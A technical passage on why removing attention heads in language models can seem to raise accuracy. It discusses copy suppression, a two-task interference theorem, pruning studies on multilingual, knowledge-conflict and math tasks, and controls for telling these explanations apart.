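Some heads do the opposite of copying. In copy suppression, a head attends to an earlier token that the model is already likely to predict and lowers that token's score, which can prevent needless repetition. The "brake" heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B similarly lower the score of whichever label came last.

Chang and colleagues found bad-performing heads that attend to the correct label in the demonstrations and lower its score. These heads' direct contributions therefore favour the wrong answer more often than guessing would, so one might expect removing them to raise accuracy.

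But a head that usefully limits copying would look just as bad when the demonstrations are correct. Suppose a head reduces the copying strength from $c$ to $c - r$, with $g = 1$, $c = 1.3$ and $r = 0.5$. With correct labels, the margin is $1.8e$. The head contributes $-0.5e$ to this, so on its own it would be right only 20% of the time when the rest of the model is right 80% of the time. Removing it raises the margin to $2.3e$ and changes no answers. With reversed labels, the margin is $0.2e$ with the head and $-0.3e$ without it, so removing the head lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%.

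A test with only correct demonstrations would miss this loss. It could even show a gain if the suppressing head sometimes pushes the right label below a wrong one. Removing the head would then correct those errors, but it would also make the model more likely to copy when it shouldn't.

The evidence from ablations is mixed. When Chang and colleagues removed the 50 worst components of Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose on two tasks and fell on two others. Some of those components may have been bad for other reasons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the suppressing heads. Gao and Gao found a higher average margin without the suppressing heads, but this is also inconclusive because the model then preferred whichever label came last.

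Suppression also complicates the removal of copying heads, because a later suppressing head has less to cancel once a copying head is gone. This is one way self-repair can arise. A copying head's direct contribution can therefore overstate how much the head hurts accuracy when labels are false and how much it helps when they are true.

Demonstrations with reversed labels would help distinguish a head that suppresses the correct label from one that misidentifies the class. A suppressing head lowers the score of the label it attends to, so with reversed labels it should lower the score of the wrong label and start to help. A head that misidentifies the class would attend to the wrong demonstrations whether or not the labels were reversed. The heads that Chang and colleagues describe attend to the correct label, which fits suppression better than a failure to find the right demonstration, but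 it doesn't show that the model benefits from them.

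## Heads that serve other tasks

A head that limits copying looks harmful in a test where copying gives the right answers. The same could happen with any head that helps on most text but lowers accuracy on one benchmark, because a language model uses the same weights for every task. Removing such a head would raise accuracy on that benchmark without regularising the model or removing a shortcut.

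Nguyen and colleagues, who found the held-out gains of 1 to 13 points described earlier, also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head. Their proof uses a very small attention model and two tasks that conflict over one feature of the input.

### Two tasks that disagree

Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be independent variables, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be positive constants. In task A the model receives $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. In task B it receives $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. $U$ is therefore a distraction in task A but useful in task B.

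Every input has three slots, $(x_0, x_1, x_2)$, with a zero for the missing variable. The model's prediction works out to a weighted sum, $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its average squared error (its risk) on each task is

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1-b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2 + (w_2-c)^2.$$

Task A needs $w_0 = 0$ and task B needs $w_0 = a$. Training on an equal mixture minimises the joint loss $(R_A+R_B)/4$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ each affect only one task, so training sets them to $b$ and $c$. The joint loss is lowest at $w_0 = a/2$, which leaves each task with a risk of $a^2/4$.

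For example, take $a = 2$ and $b = c = 1$. On task A the trained model predicts $U + V$ when the answer is $V$, and on task B it predicts $U + W$ when the answer is $2U + W$. Every prediction is off by 1, so both risks are 1 and the joint loss is 0.5.

The conflict arises because the model has to use the same $w_0$ for both tasks. The input reveals which task it belongs to, since $x_2$ is zero only in task A. A model that could multiply features could predict $a\,x_0x_2^2 + b\,x_1 + c\,x_2$ and get every answer right on both tasks. Real transformers can multiply features, and in few-shot prompting the demonstrations are meant to show which task applies. The theorem's mechanism can therefore operate in a real model only if the model doesn't fully use that information.

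### How one head ends up with the feature

The model has three heads, and each of them can respond to all three features. Head $h$ multiplies feature $j$ by

$$c_{hj} = o_{hj}\,v_{hj}\tanh(q_{hj}k_{hj}),$$

where $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$ are trained entries of its query, key, value and output matrices. The tanh comes from the softmax. Each feature attends to a fixed pair of vectors that point in opposite directions, and the difference between the two attention weights is a tanh. The heads' outputs add up, so $w_j = \sum_h c_{hj}$.

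The joint loss depends only on these sums, not on how much each head contributes to them. If each head supplied a third of every weight in the example, removing one head would lower A's risk from 1 to 0.56 and raise B's from 1 to 1.89. If one head supplied all of $w_0$ and nothing else, removing it would lower A's risk to 0.

Gradient descent favours the concentrated arrangement when all the parameters start as small random numbers. While they are small, $c_{hj}$ is roughly the product of four of them, and each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. A head that starts slightly ahead therefore pulls away. In the simplest case the four numbers are all equal to some $x$. In the worked example, their growth for the feature $U$ at first follows

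$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) = \frac{x(0)}{\sqrt{1-2x(0)^2\,t}}.$$

A head that starts at 0.02 becomes large as $t$ approaches 1,250, by which time a head that starts at 0.01 has only reached about 0.0115. Once the first head supplies all of $w_0$, no error is left to drive growth, so the other head stays small.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every random start if the initial numbers and the learning rate are small enough. Training reaches the best possible joint loss, and each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. That head is equally likely to be any of the three, independently for each feature. The probability that the head with $U$ has neither $V$ nor $W$ is therefore $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.

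### Removing or rescaling the head

When $U$ has a head of its own, multiplying that head's output by a constant changes only $w_0$. With the same values as before, the results are:

| Multiplier | Risk on task A | Risk on task B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (head removed) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 (intact) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the head makes the model perfect on task A, but performance on task B falls by three times as much as performance on task A rises. Doubling the head's output does the reverse. An experimenter would therefore judge the head harmful after testing only task A, or too weak after testing only task B.

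The 4/9 is the probability of this clean case only. Task A also benefits if the head has $U$ and $W$ but not $V$, since removing the head still lowers A's risk to 0, although B's rises to 5. If the head has both $U$ and $V$, task A loses its own signal along with the distraction, and its risk stays at 1. Removing a head with $U$ therefore helps task A two thirds of the time in this example.

Removing a head can lower squared error without raising accuracy. Suppose that only the sign of the prediction counts, as with the margin in two-label classification, and that $a = 3$ and $b = c = 1$. On task A, the intact model predicts $1.5U + V$, which always has the sign of $U$ and is right half of the time. Removing the head raises accuracy to 100% on task A but lowers it from 100% to 50% on task B. If $a = 1.5$ instead, the intact model predicts $0.75U + V$ on task A, which already has the right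 sign every time, so removing the head cannot raise accuracy.

The theorem gives the two tasks equal weight, but any one benchmark resembles only a tiny part of a language model's training data. A task that is rare in training can gain more from the removal of a head that serves common tasks. If task A made up a share $\pi$ of the training data, the same algebra would give $w_0 = (1-\pi)\,a$. With $\pi = 1\%$ and $a = 2$, removing the head would reduce A's risk from 3.92 to 0 and raise B's from almost 0 to 4.

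### What the theorem assumes

The model has a single attention layer and no MLPs. Its weight matrices are diagonal, which prevents features from mixing, and it receives the features ready-made. The data contain no noise. Training uses exact averages over all possible inputs instead of a finite sample, so the model cannot overfit and the gain on task A can't come from regularisation or luck.

The small number of features probably matters most. Suppose a task used 2,000 other features and training assigned each at random to one of SmolLM3's 576 heads. The chance that a particular conflicting feature shared its head with none of them would be $(575/576)^{2000}$, or about 3%. Real training surely doesn't assign features at random, but if features far outnumber heads, most heads will hold a mixture, and removing one will also do the task some harm.

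Some evidence suggests that components devoted to a single kind of task are hard to find. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tried to measure which neurons matter to reasoning, but could not separate importance for reasoning from general importance. It also could not locate importance more finely than in groups of about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. Heads are larger units and may behave differently.

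Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the theorem explains the gains in their language models. Finding out whether real heads behave like this takes experiments, and three earlier studies removed heads that seemed to interfere with a task.

### Interference between languages

A multilingual model of fixed size gets worse at each language as its developers add more languages. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, suggested that some heads specialise in patterns from particular languages and add noise when the text is in another. They fine-tuned XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples only, then tested it in up to 15 languages without demonstrations.

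They scored each head by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine switching the heads on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of head $h$ is the average change in accuracy when its turn comes,

$$\varphi_h = \text{average over orders of}\ \big[\text{acc}(S \cup \{h\}) - \text{acc}(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of heads already on. Unlike the gradient score that Bansal and colleagues used on OPT-66B, it has a sign, so it separates heads that hurt from heads that help. Held and Yang estimated it from 512 examples per language, counting only the steps with at least half of the heads on, and removed the heads whose values were reliably negative.

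On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, this meant removing four to nine heads per language. Accuracy on separate test questions rose in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.59 points. The table gives results for five of them, and its last two columns show the results when Held and Yang removed the four heads chosen for English, or four random ones.

| Language | Intact | Own choice of heads removed | English choice removed | Random heads removed |
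|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 81.7% |
| German | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| Chinese | 73.5% | 77.2% | 76.3% | 70.7% |
| Urdu | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 61.0% |
| Swahili | 63.4% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Removing random heads clearly hurt performance, so the gains depended on which heads were removed. The control supported this less strongly on a second task, labelling words by part of speech. Removing 18 selected heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%. About two fifths of the larger gain therefore did not require choosing the right heads.

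The fifth head in layer six looks like the head in the theorem. Its Shapley value on XNLI was positive for Swahili and strongly negative for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example it linked two forms of the verb "to live". It was among the four heads chosen for English, so the English column of the table reflects its removal. Swahili lost 0.1 points in that column, while the other 14 languages gained 1.7 on average.

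The loss of 0.1 is in the predicted direction, but on 5,000 questions it is well within sampling error. Other heads in the set may also have been harmful in Swahili, which would hide a real loss from this one. Held and Yang suggest that the head captures a pattern that is rare even in Swahili. In line with this, all the tokens attended mainly to separators in 56% of Swahili inputs and 41% of inputs in other languages. Researchers often read this kind of attention as a sign that nothing in the input is relevant to the head.

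A head that is harmful in 14 of 15 languages may still help with the model's original training task, filling in hidden words, and interfere only after fine-tuning. That would explain why the model has such a head. Held and Yang did not measure how removing it affects performance on the original task.

### Stored knowledge and the prompt

A clearer trade-off appears when the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome," before each question that a model could answer from memory. On average, the eight models, which had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, gave the remembered answer 49.7% of the time and the answer from the prompt 50.3% of the time.

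Some heads in the later layers retrieve the remembered answer ("memory heads") and others retrieve the one in the prompt ("context heads"). To score a head, Jin and colleagues replaced its output with the one it produced when a meaningless marker stood in for the country or for the false capital. They held the other heads' outputs fixed and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. They then zeroed the heads that most reduced its preference for the answer they wanted, usually 5% of all heads.

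| Heads removed | Remembered answer | Answer from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Those opposing the remembered answer | 93.7% | 3.0% |
| Those opposing the answer from the prompt | 7.8% | 88.8% |

Heads chosen using questions about capital cities also worked on other facts. On questions about official languages, use of the remembered answer rose from 27% to 71%. The figures are averages over the eight models, some of them calculated from the individual results.

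This closely fits the theorem's pattern. Removing the context heads raises the score by 44 points when the benchmark tests for true capitals, but lowers it by 47 when the benchmark tests whether the model follows the document it is given. Both kinds of head are useful, because a document can be wrong and a model's stored facts can be out of date.

However, the loss in the table is partly automatic. Nearly every answer is either the remembered one or the one from the prompt, so when one becomes more common the other becomes rarer. To measure the harm properly, an experimenter would use prompts that don't conflict with the remembered answer. Removing memory heads should lower accuracy on questions without any document. Removing context heads should lower it on questions about facts that appear only in the document, and on few-shot tasks with arbitrary labels.

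Jin and colleagues tested a realistic use. They gave three of the models 1,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant, and removed heads that reduced the models' use of the passages. Removing 3% of the heads raised the average score by 4.8 points. Removing 5% raised it by only 2.6 points, which suggests that the additional heads were useful even for this task. Jin and colleagues write that the effect of pruning on the models' other abilities "remains unexplored".

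### Mathematical reasoning

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* is by Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), a different group from the one behind the theorem. They removed single heads from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trying every head in four layers, and tested each altered model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in seven subjects. They conclude that removing heads often helps and may act as "a useful form of regularization".

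Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, whose accuracy on counting and probability rose from 63% to 79% when they removed one head in layer 15. MATH500 has only 38 problems in that subject, so the rise was from 24 right answers to 30. If removing a head changed six outcomes at random, all six would be corrections once in 64 tries, and there were 48 heads to try in each of seven subjects. The researchers picked the best head and measured its gain on the same problems, so the whole gain could be luck. Their summary plots show only the best head's gain in each subject and layer, and that gain would be positive almost everywhere even if no head had a real effect.

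If a head serves other tasks, disrupting it should do harm somewhere, and accuracy did fall in some subjects. Without one head in layer 21, the same model's accuracy rose from 49% to 61% in geometry and fell from 66% to 59% in precalculus. Over all 500 problems, it got seven more right. Without another head in that layer, its accuracy rose to 56% in geometry but fell from 89% to 81% in number theory, and it got nine fewer problems right overall. Each subject has so few problems that both the gains and the losses could be due to chance, although they look like trade-offs between subjects.

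Better evidence comes from a system that picks which head to remove for each question. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen trained it on 1,500 problems and tested it on others, where it solved more than ordinary sampling or removing random heads did. The advantage was largest with one to four attempts per problem. If the right head to remove depends on the question, most heads must be useful on some questions and harmful on others. But a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so more varied answers may explain some of the benefit when there were several attempts. The system was tested only on mathematics, so any harm to the model's other abilities is unknown.

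### The cost elsewhere

A head that serves another task computes something correct for that task, so it isn't following a shortcut. Removing it should therefore lower accuracy on that task. This is the main prediction that separates this explanation from the others.

Removing almost any head does a little damage, as happened with the random heads in XLM-R. If a head serves another task, removing it should therefore lower the score on that task more than removing comparable random heads does. The loss should also appear when the labels are balanced, because removing a head biased towards one label also lowers accuracy wherever that label is common.

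Even with these conditions, the categories overlap. If a head copies labels from the demonstrations, that behaviour can count as a "shortcut" under one scoring rule and as an "other task" under another.

Removing a head may also do harm that is spread over too many other tasks to detect. The theorem has only one other task, so the whole increase in loss falls on it. Suppose instead that a benchmark resembles one part in 10,000 of the training data, and that removing a head lowers the loss on it by 0.5. If the intact model had the lowest possible average loss, the loss on everything else would have to rise, but an average rise of 0.00005 would be enough. Real training also stops short of the lowest possible loss, so removing some heads might help one task without harming any others.

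Accuracy tests are not nearly sensitive enough to detect effects of this kind. If removing a head changes the outcome on 2% of questions, a test needs about 80,000 questions for a loss of 0.1 percentage points to reach two standard errors. Finding no loss on three or four benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against this explanation, though a large and specific loss would strongly support it.

It is also unsafe to rely on one general measure such as perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports a way of choosing what to prune that destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity. Gan and Isola's random changes to the weights tended to help one task and harm others, which also suggests that the damage is easiest to see by testing each task separately.

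Nguyen and colleagues already have most of what such a test would need. Their results table gives the effect of disrupting each of their twelve sets of heads, but only on the benchmark used to choose that set. Trying every set on the other three benchmarks would take 36 more evaluations. The set to start with is the one whose disruption raised SmolLM3's arithmetic score by 13 points, because a set that harms arithmetic this much would be surprising unless it helped a lot on other tasks.

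## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

If removing a head greatly lowers accuracy on one other task, the head probably helped with that task. But removing a head with a recency bias could cause the same drop if the task depends on order. Most single tests are ambiguous in this way, so an experimenter has to combine several.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when removing one head or a small set of heads seems to raise few-shot accuracy. Regularisation here has its looser meaning, that disturbing the model helps no matter which heads are disturbed.

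| Test | Chance | Regularisation | Label bias | Position bias | Copying shortcut | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, repeated searches | Gain vanishes, heads differ | Gain lasts, heads differ | Gain lasts, same heads | Gain lasts, same heads | Gain lasts, same heads | Gain lasts, same heads |
| Random heads, equal-size noise | Chosen heads do no better | Random ones help as much | Chosen heads help more | Chosen heads help more | Chosen heads help more | Chosen heads help more |
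| Calibrate, then ablate | No gain | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears if each order has its own constant | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Class separation | No change | Rises | No change | No change in one order, rises in mixed orders | Rises | Rises |
| Reorder the demonstrations | No pattern | Similar gain | Same label favoured | Favoured label changes | Push follows the similar demonstrations | Similar gain |
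| Use new label words | No pattern | Similar gain | Gain changes or disappears | Similar gain | Push moves to the new words | Similar gain |
| Change the class balance | No pattern | Similar gain | Loss if the favoured label is common | Same, if one label always comes last | Similar gain | Similar gain |
| Data on which the shortcut misleads | No pattern | No special increase | Larger gain on the other label | Larger gain when the last label is wrong | Larger gain when the copied label is wrong | No special increase |
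| Other tasks | Ordinary small loss | No loss, perhaps gains | Loss where the favoured label is common | Loss where order matters | Loss with arbitrary labels | Large loss on a particular task |
| Average over random perturbations | No gain | Gain | Possible gain, until calibrated | Possible gain, until calibrated | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |

### New questions and repeated searches

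A gain due to chance should disappear when the selected head is tested on new questions, because picking the best of many heads inflates the gain only on the questions used for picking. Repeating the whole search on a different discovery set also shows whether it selects the same heads.

If two searches each picked 3 of 576 heads at random, they would share at least one head 1.6% of the time. But chance gains are more likely from heads whose disruption changes many answers. If both searches picked at random from the 20 most disruptive heads, they would share at least one head 40% of the time and at least two less than 5% of the time. Sharing one head is therefore weak evidence against chance, while sharing two is much stronger evidence. If the searches found different heads with similar gains, that would suggest regularisation, or a bias that disrupting any one of many heads can offset.

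The search method also affects which heads an experiment finds. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and MLPs that matter most to six tasks, in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, two standard search methods found sets that shared, on average, only 23% of their combined components. Sets that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. If only one method finds a head, its selection may reflect the method more than the task.

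### Random heads and random noise

The chosen set of heads can be compared with 19 random sets that match it in number of heads and layers. If the chosen set is no better than random, disrupting it will raise accuracy more than disrupting any of the 19 one time in 20. This gives a test at the 5% level without assuming how the gains are distributed. The comparison has to use held-out questions, because the questions used to choose the heads would favour the chosen set.

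Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found in *BiasGym* that removing random heads can also reduce stereotyping. They removed 12 heads they had linked to national stereotypes, and had another language model rate the stereotyping in the answers from 0 to 3. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average rating fell from 1.34 to 0.91 with the chosen heads removed, and to 1.19 with random heads removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 1.49 to 1.14 with the chosen heads removed and to 1.22 with random ones removed, so the random reduction was about three quarters as large. They don't report how much the random results varied.

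Adding noise of equal size controls for how strongly a removal disturbs the model. Zeroing a head subtracts a vector from the residual stream, and the control instead adds a random vector of the same length. This is a weak control, because in a space of $d$ dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Qwen2.5-7B, where $d$ is 3,584, a random vector's direct effect on the margin is typically about a sixtieth that of an equally long vector pointing from one label towards the other. Almost any head that affects the labels directly will stand out against such noise, so zeroing random heads is the stricter comparison.

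Averaging accuracy over the random runs also shows whether disturbance helps without selection or voting. Noise can raise this average just by weakening a label bias, as in the earlier example of a biased film-review model, so the experimenter should calibrate the scores first. More random sets make the average more precise, but every comparison also uses the intact model's accuracy, and only more questions reduce the error in that figure.

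### Calibration and class separation

Calibrating first and then ablating requires separate corrections for the intact and ablated models, both estimated on questions outside the test set. The gain is the difference between the two calibrated accuracies. Using the same correction for both models could misstate the gain. Suppose a head adds 0.8 to every margin and the intact model's correction subtracts 0.8. Applying that correction after removing the head would leave every margin 0.8 too low, so a harmless removal would look damaging.

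Class separation can be measured without choosing a threshold at all. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random positive input has a higher margin than a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(M_{\text{positive}} > M_{\text{negative}}).$$

A constant label push can lower accuracy but leaves the AUC unchanged.

A position bias can lower the AUC when the last demonstration's label varies between questions. In the earlier example with average margins of ±1.2, the AUC is 95.5%, and a recency push of 0.8 does not change it if the same label always comes last. If each question has its own demonstrations and either label is equally likely to come last, the push raises some margins and lowers others, and the AUC falls to 90.6%. Removing the recency head then improves class separation, although the head never responded to the content of the review.

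When the model can answer with any word, a gain may come from the format. Yang and colleagues report the share of answers that are valid labels alongside accuracy, which helps with this problem because

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of valid answers} \times \text{accuracy among valid answers}.$$

If the share of valid answers rises from 90% to 97% and accuracy among them stays at 80%, overall accuracy rises by 5.6 points, even though the model is no better at telling the classes apart.

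### Changing the prompt and the questions

Comparing margins across different orders of the demonstrations separates a label bias from a recency bias. A copying head should keep promoting the labels of similar demonstrations wherever they appear.

Replacing the label words in both the demonstrations and the scoring, for example "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad", tests whether the gain depends on the words themselves. If the gain disappears, the head may have favoured one of the old words, but that isn't the only possible explanation. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the heads that had recognised the original labels had much less effect. Those heads depended on particular words but didn't necessarily favour one over the other.

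Testing a different class balance requires no new runs. If removing the head changes accuracy by $\Delta_+$ on positive inputs and $\Delta_-$ on negative ones, the overall gain when a share $\pi$ of the inputs is positive is

$$\pi\,\Delta_+ + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_-.$$

If removing the head raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other, removal will stop helping at some class balance in the test set. If it raises accuracy on both classes, removal will help at every balance. The demonstrations should stay the same, since changing their balance can create a new bias.

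If the head follows a shortcut, disrupting it should raise accuracy mainly where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. To test for copying, for example, the experimenter can use demonstrations with false labels, which is where removing copying heads helped GPT-J most. Random heads are needed as a control here too, because a shortcut can produce wrong answers with small margins, which noise also corrects more easily. The results support a shortcut if the gain increases more from ordinary to misleading data for the chosen heads than for random heads.

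### Accuracy on other tasks

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had found to favour wrong answers on some narrow tasks. But on ordinary text, the head reduces the model's loss. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

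Half of this head's benefit came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. An average over ordinary text would make the benefit look small, so it is worth sorting the text by how much removing the head changes each prediction and reading the extreme cases. When McDougall and colleagues sampled from that 5%, about 80% of the cases were copy suppression.

A loss on another task doesn't prove that the head specialises in it, though. When Li and Subramani removed the components they had identified for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 or 5.4 points more, depending on the search method, than when they removed the components identified for other tasks. Many of these components were MLPs that most tasks seem to need. Addition was an exception, since removing the components identified only for addition cut accuracy by 95% on addition but by 25% on the other tasks.

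### Zero against mean ablation

Mean ablation over the task's inputs keeps the constant part of a head's output, while zero ablation removes the whole output. Leaving aside how later components react, a constant push toward certain labels should therefore survive mean ablation but disappear under zero ablation. An error that varies with the input should disappear under both.

A head can have both faults. Suppose that, without the head, margins average ±1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the head adds a constant 0.8 plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. An experimenter can also remove only the constant part, by subtracting the head's average output and keeping the variation. With balanced classes, the results are:

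| Version of the head | Constant push | Input-dependent errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | Present | 79.6% |
| Mean ablation | Present | Removed | 81.6% |
| Average subtracted | Removed | Present | 84.8% |
| Zero ablation | Removed | Removed | 88.5% |

Most of the gain in this example comes from removing the constant push. The two separate gains add up to 7.4 points, but the combined gain is 8.9, so an experimenter can't divide it exactly between the two faults.

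The choice of reference inputs determines which parts of a head's output mean ablation treats as constant. For instance, mean ablation keeps a recency push unless the average covers both orders of the demonstrations. Averaging over unrelated text may also remove a push that comes from the task's template.

A gain that appears only under zero ablation might also be a side effect of the unusual internal states that zeroing can create. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports the opposite pattern in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, where zeroing did much less damage than using the mean.

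Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage: losing the information in a component's output, and inserting a value that misleads later components. They replace the output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(\text{model}(x; a),\, \text{model}(x)\big),$$

where $\text{model}(x; a)$ is the model's prediction with the component's output set to $a$. On a task in GPT-2 Small that requires naming the right person, the increase in loss for the median component was only 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the apparent damage from the usual methods therefore came from the inserted value.

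The value that an ablation inserts can mislead a model, and presumably it can also help by accident. If a gain appears under zero ablation but not under mean or optimal ablation, it may come from removing the head's constant push towards certain labels, or from an unusual internal state that the zero creates. Calibration can help to decide between these causes. Correcting the intact model's scores should reproduce the gain in the first case but not in the second. For optimal ablation, the constant $a^*$ should be fitted to the intact model's own predictions, as in Li and Janson's definition. Fitting it to the right answers would let it correct a label bias that came from other components.

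### Controls in a study of physics questions

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) combined several of these controls in *Confidence Without Cause*. They measured confidence and used prompts without demonstrations, but the design would also suit few-shot experiments.

Each physics question came in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail. One question asks for the torque on a system, which is 6.928 newton-metres, and also mentions a separate wrench that produces 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 newton-metres, depending on the version. Software checked that the detail could not affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues measured $S$, the largest drop in the log-probability of the right answer compared with the first version. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log-probability dropped by 10.0 when the wrench's torque was 6.9.

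They knocked out four heads in layer 16 on 20 questions where the model was highly sensitive to such a detail. Their outcome was the recovery,

$$\frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}},$$

which is 1 if the drop disappears. They compared it with the recovery from other interventions:

| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Four heads in layer 16 knocked out | 1.870 |
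| One of them (head 11) knocked out | 1.848 |
| Knockout in layer 10 instead | 0.374 |
| Activations from a similar question with a stable answer | 0.590 |
| Activations from a question with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from an unrelated question | −0.037 |
| Random perturbations of equal size (20 per question) | 0.021 |

The effect is clearly larger than generic disruption would produce. The knockout beat the random perturbations on all 20 questions, although this is a fairly easy test for the reason given above. The knockout in layer 10, a harder comparison, had only a fifth of the effect. The effect also depends heavily on head 11, since no combination without it recovered more than 0.24.

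However, a recovery of 1.87 means that $S$ went from its original value to about −0.87 times that value, so the model became more confident in the other versions than in the first. An ideal solver would be equally confident in all of them, so this is an overcorrection. Limiting each question's recovery to 1 gives an average of 0.969 but hides this reversal.

Activations from unrelated questions did not shrink the drop, which Mishra and colleagues treat as the expected null result. But if those activations replaced the output of the same heads, they should have removed any information about the irrelevant detail and so made the drop smaller. The knockout may therefore work partly by removing something constant or by creating an unusual state. Mean ablation could help to check this.

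They also tested the heads on ten questions not used to select them. Recovery was above 0.5 on all five questions with another kind of irrelevant variable, such as a wall temperature, but on only one of the five that restated the same quantity in different units. The heads seem to respond to distracting numbers and not to every change in wording, but ten questions are too few to be sure.

Mishra and colleagues used accuracy to check for damage. They sensibly fixed a tolerance of 5% in advance, so they could not decide afterwards how much damage was acceptable. Accuracy on 40 held-out questions went from 0.700 to 0.713, but with so few questions the check could miss a real loss of several points. The same approach had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

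### What blurs the tests

Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing head, also occurs between whole attention layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this even in models trained without dropout, so it isn't just a result of training a model to cope with missing parts.

Removing a single head can fail to expose a shortcut if another head compensates. Suppose one head adds 0.8 to the margin by copying a wrong label and a second head adds 0.1. If the second head's contribution rises to 0.5 when the first is removed, the total falls only from 0.9 to 0.5. An experimenter might conclude that copying matters little, even though removing both heads would eliminate the whole contribution. Testing pairs of heads can reveal this, but it requires many more runs.

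McDougall and colleagues found backup heads of this kind when they removed GPT-2 Small's main copying heads on a task that requires naming the right person. Weaker copy suppression explained another 39% of the compensation.

Holding all later components at their outputs from the intact model can separate a head's own effect from these reactions. If the gain remains, the head's direct contribution is enough to explain it. If the gain appears only when later components can react, the problem may be how they use the head's output. Rushing and Nanda found heads in Pythia-410M whose direct contribution had no clear correlation with the effect of ablating them, so the two can differ greatly.

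Ablating a head changes the final normalisation's divisor by different amounts on different inputs, which can also distort AUC, the measure of class separation. In an RMSNorm model, this can't flip the sign of a margin, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher margin. Small changes in AUC are therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also computes AUC using each input's divisor from before the ablation.

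One head may do several things, some useful and some harmful, and removing only part of its output can help to separate them. For a two-label task, the experimenter can split the output into a part along the direction that moves the margin directly and a remainder that affects the answer only through later components. The experimenter can also block the head's attention to the demonstration labels and leave the rest intact.

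Finally, one explanation may account for only part of a gain. If calibration removes 3 points of a 5-point gain, label bias probably explains part of the gain, and the remaining 2 points need separate tests.

### A five-point gain, tested step by step

Suppose an experimenter finds three heads whose removal raises few-shot accuracy on film reviews from 75% to 80%. The discovery set has 2,000 reviews, half of them positive. Every prompt has the same eight demonstrations, ending with a positive one. The experimenter has saved the margins from this search and has another 2,000 reviews, also half positive, for testing.

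The table shows two hypothetical outcomes and lists the tests by how many extra prompts the model has to process, starting with the fewest.

| Test | Cost | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviews | 4,000 | 75.0% → 79.0% | 75.0% → 79.0% |
| Accuracy on positive reviews | 0 | 93.6% → 87.2% | 75.2% → 79.1% |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 0 | 56.4% → 70.8% | 74.8% → 78.9% |
| Accuracy after calibration | 0 | 80.0% → 80.0% | 75.1% → 79.1% |
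| AUC | 0 | 88.3% → 88.3% | 83.0% → 87.3% |
| Mean ablation | 2,000 | 75.0% → 75.1% | 75.0% → 78.6% |
| Change in average margin, original order | 0 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Change in average margin, negative demonstration last | 4,000 | +0.36 | +0.01 |

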